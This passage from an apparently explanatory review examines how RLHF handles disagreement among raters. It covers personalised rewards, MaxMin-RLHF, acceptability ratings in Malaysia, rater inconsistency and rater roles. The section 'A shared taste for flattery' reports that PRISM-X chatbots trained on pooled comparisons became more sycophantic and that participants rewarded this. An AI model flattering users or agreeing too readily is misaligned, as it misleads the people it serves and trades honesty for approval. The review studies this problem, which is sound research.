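The method can find strong personal preferences when they exist. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with conflicting tastes, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%. The method also recovered opposite preferences that they planted in the PRISM data. But real preferences may be weaker, or may depend on features that the list of numbers represents poorly. That list came from a reward model that may have discarded details on which people disagree, because it was trained on pooled comparisons.

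Bose and colleagues reported much better results for *LoRe*, but Eldagla and colleagues traced the difference to an error in the published code. The code stored preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred response from its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

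Other results are mixed on whether more data from each person helps. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that accuracy on a personalised dataset rose from 60% with one example comparison per user to 73% with three, and that a fourth didn't help, which suggests that a few comparisons can be enough for some models and datasets. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that having more annotations from a person made no significant difference to how accurately models predicted that person, and that the models were more accurate for people who agreed with others. The people whom a pooled reward serves worst may therefore also be the hardest to model individually.

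*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation by bringing back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. They talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers trained the first on everyone's pooled PRISM comparisons, and the second on the same comparisons with a small set of numbers for each person. The third, the baseline, was an off-the-shelf Llama model with no PRISM training, and the fourth had a written description of the participant. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the chatbot with per-person numbers 5.8 points above the baseline and the pooled one 4.3 points above it, so pooled training achieved about three quarters of the gain. The written description lowered ratings, mainly because it led to shorter answers.

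People's inconsistency limits what any personal model can achieve. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated and ranked the chatbots after each set of conversations, but the chatbot they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Their general wishes were steadier, with 92% agreeing, when shown the description of ideal chatbot behaviour they had written two years earlier, that it still reflected their preferences. Like the analysis of HealthBench, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using repeated observations to separate disagreement between people from change within a person.

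### A shared taste for flattery

*PRISM-X* also gives an example of a preference that raters share but would probably not defend as a standard. Both chatbots trained on PRISM comparisons became more sycophantic, agreeing too readily and flattering users more. An automated grader scored them half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the two chatbots without that training. Each extra point of sycophancy went with about 2.3 more points of participant preference, even after the researchers controlled for length and other traits. By Hart's test, flattery would be a norm only if people found fault with a chatbot that did not flatter them.

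Inspecting the shared reward does not reliably show what it contains. Eldagla and colleagues used examples written by a language model to build directions representing qualities such as confidence and formatting, then compared their shared reward with those directions. The similarities were weak, and the directions changed when a different language model wrote the examples, with the direction for repetition reversing.

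### Separate rewards for groups

If people fall into a few groups with conflicting preferences, a developer can fit a reward for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group that is worst off:

maximise [lowest average reward of any group − penalty for moving away from the original model]

Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another. One chatbot gets an average reward of 10 from the larger group and 0 from the smaller, while an alternative gets 7 and 6. The first has the higher overall average, 9.0 against 6.9, but the second ranks higher under the max-min rule because its lowest group average is 6 rather than 0.

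This reasoning depends on comparing scores between groups, which the Bradley–Terry model does not allow by itself. The smaller group's scores would fit its comparisons just as well if 10 points were added to each. The first chatbot would then score 10 in both groups and the alternative would score 7 and 16, so the rule would choose the first. The developer has to set a common zero, perhaps by giving the original chatbot's average response a score of 0 in every group. The groups' scores also need a comparable scale. If one group's raters choose less consistently, its fitted scores will be closer together even if its members care just as much.

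*MPO* (2025) notes that the method also has practical drawbacks, since it requires several reward models and balancing competing goals makes training unstable. One comparison per rater can be enough if the developer already knows each rater's group and each group is large. If the groups are unknown, each rater must make several comparisons to show which tastes go together.

Protecting the worst-off group produces a compromise, which may be a way of answering that nobody in either group considers right. Each group's reward also averages its members' tastes, so it has the same Borda problem if they disagree. Preference comparisons also don't show whether either response was good enough. A rater who sees two responses with invented facts still has to choose one or call a tie. This is a reason to ask raters which responses are acceptable instead of which is best.

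## Malaysian raters asked which answers are acceptable

Asking raters which responses are acceptable also comes closer to Hart's test for a norm than asking them to rank responses. Raters find fault with a response when they call it unacceptable, but they may rank it last only because they like the others more.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four responses to each request and let them mark any as unacceptable. One request was about whether people should stop eating beef, and one response insisted that they should. Of the 14 people who judged that response, 12 ranked it last or joint last, but only eight of them marked it as unacceptable. Rankings alone would not have shown that the other four could tolerate it.

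Acceptability ratings also have drawbacks. A strict rater accepts fewer responses than a lenient one, even if both would rank them identically. This brings back the level noise that comparisons avoid, which was also present in the physicians' grades of "met" or "not met". The developer also can't learn from the ratings which of two acceptable responses is better.

### Several acceptable answers to one request

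In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected acceptability ratings in Malaysia, where people of different regions, religions and languages often see public questions differently. They use the date of the country's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A Malaysian may reasonably give either date. If a developer rewards only the more popular one, the chatbot will learn to treat the other as worse.

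The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into requests. Three models each wrote a response to every request. Three randomly assigned participants then judged each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none. The final data cover 20 participants, 107 requests and 963 ratings.

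For 85 of the requests (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two raters. One request, for example, was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A developer who kept only the most accepted response would discard the second, although most raters found it acceptable. Chua and colleagues call such discarded responses "hidden consensus".

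Keeping a single winner also exaggerated the differences between the three models. The first model's response won 57 requests, the second's 36 and the third's 14, yet each model had majority support on 73 to 80 requests. The first model's lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke ties, since 44 requests had no single most accepted response.

### What chance would produce

Participants marked 625 of the 963 ratings "acceptable", which is 64.9%. Suppose each rating had been the toss of a coin that came up "acceptable" 64.9% of the time. The probability that at least two of three raters accept a response would be:

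3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717

The same formula then gives the probability that at least two of a request's three responses have majority support:

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805

Chance would therefore produce about 86 such requests, and the study found 85. The 79% mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses. If they had accepted 40% of responses at random, it would have been about 28%. Chua and colleagues suggest that 79% is probably a lower bound, because some requests about a region or ethnic group went to raters from outside it. Even if they are right, a result this close to chance is weak evidence that several responses each met a shared standard.

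The published totals imply that all three raters rejected at least 24 of the 321 responses, more than the roughly 14 expected by chance. These unanimous rejections are better evidence of a shared limit than the 79% is. Overall agreement was still low, since the same totals imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.08 and 0.30.

People can agree much more than this about what is acceptable. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes 1,580 replies that two annotators each judged as acceptable or not. They agreed on 87.7% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.73, and chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in 62% of situations. The lower agreement in Chua and colleagues' study is unsurprising, because they deliberately chose contested topics and told participants that there was no single correct answer.

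They also checked whether some participants would accept almost anything. Individuals accepted between 1.33 and 2.69 responses per request on average, and those who accepted more matched the majority about as often as the others. But this check is weak because each participant helps form the majority. If one rater accepts a response, only one of the other two has to accept it to make a majority, which would happen by chance 88% of the time.

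Many of the responses may also have been too similar. The researchers told one model to agree with the user, another to disagree and the third to stay balanced, but on sensitive topics the responses sometimes converged on cautious positions. People who accept three sensible responses may be applying one standard that all three meet, rather than several standards. A stronger test would use responses that contradict each other, such as one that gives only 1957 and another that gives only 1963.

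More raters would help as well. If 40% of Malaysians would accept a response, most of a random panel of three would still accept it 35% of the time, compared with 15% for a panel of 25. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset with 25 quality ratings for each of 750 responses.

### How design choices change the trained model

Chua and colleagues did not train a model on their ratings, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models and compared several ways of using ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related requests on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and their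 ratings differed 85% of the time.

Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men tended to give lower toxicity ratings than women, and conservatives rated responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18% less toxic, but their appendix gives an odds ratio of 0.82. This means men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower, not that their scores were 18% lower. Raters also disagreed within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

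The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the data and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. In the table, an effect of 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

| Design choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| **Rater group** | |
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity −0.035 |
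| **Rating scale, compared with no training** | |
| Five points | Toxicity −0.242 |
| Three points | Toxicity −0.225 |
| Two points | Toxicity −0.198 |
| **Treatment of disagreement, compared with no training** | |
| Keep every rating | Toxicity −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | Toxicity −0.229 |
| Take the majority | Toxicity −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | Toxicity −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | Toxicity −0.039 |
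| **Optimisation method, compared with no training** | |
| DPO | Toxicity −0.159, emotional awareness +0.084 |
| GRPO | Toxicity −0.020, emotional awareness +0.029 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Changing the training method or how disagreement was handled had a larger effect than changing the group of raters. A developer who recruits diverse raters can therefore lose much of the benefit through later choices that look purely technical.

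The researchers made the shorter scales by merging categories of the five-point ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. Their comparison of scales therefore measures only what a developer loses by discarding detail. People might have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is informative, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that it helps to count every rater's judgment. Averaging does this too, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement by turning ratings of 1 and 5 into a 3. Keeping only unanimous ratings worked worst, but it also left little data to train on because raters disagreed so often.

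Lower toxicity also is not evidence that a model represents the raters' views accurately. If many of them thought a blunt response was fine, an accurate model might score as more toxic.

### Ratings without a settled preference

All these methods assume that a rating reflects the rater's opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings may not. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

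Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, the same treatment sounds better when described by its 90% survival rate than by its 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes and constructed preferences from measurement artefacts, such as a misread task, and from genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable across occasions and wordings. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and using methods that represent diverse values only for genuine preferences.

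The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, where some participants had rated an identical exchange more than once. In 44 cases, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and then 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

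The researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency and classified them by judging the content, so these figures do not mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. PRISM participants also rated up to four responses side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the responses next to it. Asking whether the greeting was acceptable would probably have avoided the inconsistency here, because the participant could have said yes all three times.

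A supporter of the standard methods could argue that inconsistency is just occasion noise. If someone prefers response A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry model can treat this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences, but object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to irrelevant wording.

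Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' inconsistency need not cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model, and nobody has shown that it would.

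Repeating some questions, as with the pathologists' biopsies, can show how settled people's preferences are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared pairs of responses and later judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models, which meant also discarding any slight preferences that were real.

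Repetition can't show whether raters interpret a question the same way. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. To detect this, a developer has to ask them what they think the word means.

### Shifts in a rater's state

Occasion noise averages out if raters' moods are unrelated, but working conditions can shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this a rater state shift. They suggest that people who rate distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort.

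Suppose that raters are normally split evenly between a comforting response and a more measured one. If 20% of the ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one, its overall share is:

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only measure the 53% more precisely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 53% corresponds to a lead of 0.12 points for the comforting response. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

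Shared conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce adds. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the group accounts for 10% of the variance in their judgments, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Their agreement would also be misleading, since raters who share a state may agree because of it.

The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but little about people who compare chatbot responses, and none yet that strain changes which responses they choose. Outside researchers usually can't see what a rater viewed earlier, how long the session lasted or when they took breaks.

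Researchers would therefore begin the proposed audit by sending each model 200 requests, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. They would then measure features such as how early a response offers comfort and how often it moves on to practical help. Strained raters should produce models that are unusually comforting about distress but ordinary on neutral topics. A developer could also produce this pattern on purpose, so the audit can identify suspicious models but not the cause.

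Developers with access to rater records could test the cause more directly by checking whether raters' choices drift during a session, or whether many raters' choices shift together after a rise in distressing content. The test would be stronger if raters saw a standard set of comparisons at randomly chosen times. Experiments that deliberately expose people to stress would need ethical review.

### Three roles for raters

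Even when ratings are stable and considered, a developer still has to decide what to do when raters disagree. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the answer depends on the raters' role. They may be extending the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time to consider, giving evidence about facts or a community's standards, or exercising authority over how the system behaves. The two kinds of evidence need to be treated differently.

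| Role | Suitable raters | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgment | People who judge as the designer would | Treat it as error and take the majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the proportions on each side |
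| Authority | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Coyne's clearest example of the first role is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with their judgments. In this role, a rater who disagrees with the designer has made a mistake, even if most of the public would agree with the rater.

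Taking the majority answer can also be sensible when raters judge facts, such as whether a chatbot recommended the right dose of a medicine. If each rater is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a larger majority is more likely to be right. But if the developer wants to know whether a community finds a word offensive, reporting a 60–40 split as "offensive" would discard the division of opinion that the developer set out to measure.

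In the third role, raters resemble a small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are and how the developer chose them, even if the question has no correct answer. Coyne recommends this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position or refuse to answer. The role requires a representative group of raters and a developer who has agreed to follow the group's decision. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point and thinks fairness to minorities may justify another procedure.

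Some roles for raters conflict with each other. For example, a developer can't claim that raters have independent authority while removing those who disagree with the company. High agreement between raters is a reasonable quality check when they report facts, but not when they represent a divided public. Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for different qualities. A company might set its chatbot's tone itself, ask experts about accuracy and consult the public about offence.

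Chua and colleagues' instructions were vague about whose standard participants should apply. The study asked whether a response was acceptable "to you", but also whether it was acceptable as a reply "in the Malaysian context". One participant may have given a personal opinion while another reported what Malaysians generally tolerate, which could explain some of the disagreement. Either way, 20 participants are too few to represent the country.

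A developer looking for a shared norm could ask raters separately whether they find a response acceptable and whether they think most people in their community would. The second question measures part of what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. If most raters reject a response and expect others to reject it too, they may well share a norm against it. If they reject it but expect others to accept it, they may be expressing personal taste, or they may share a standard without knowing it.
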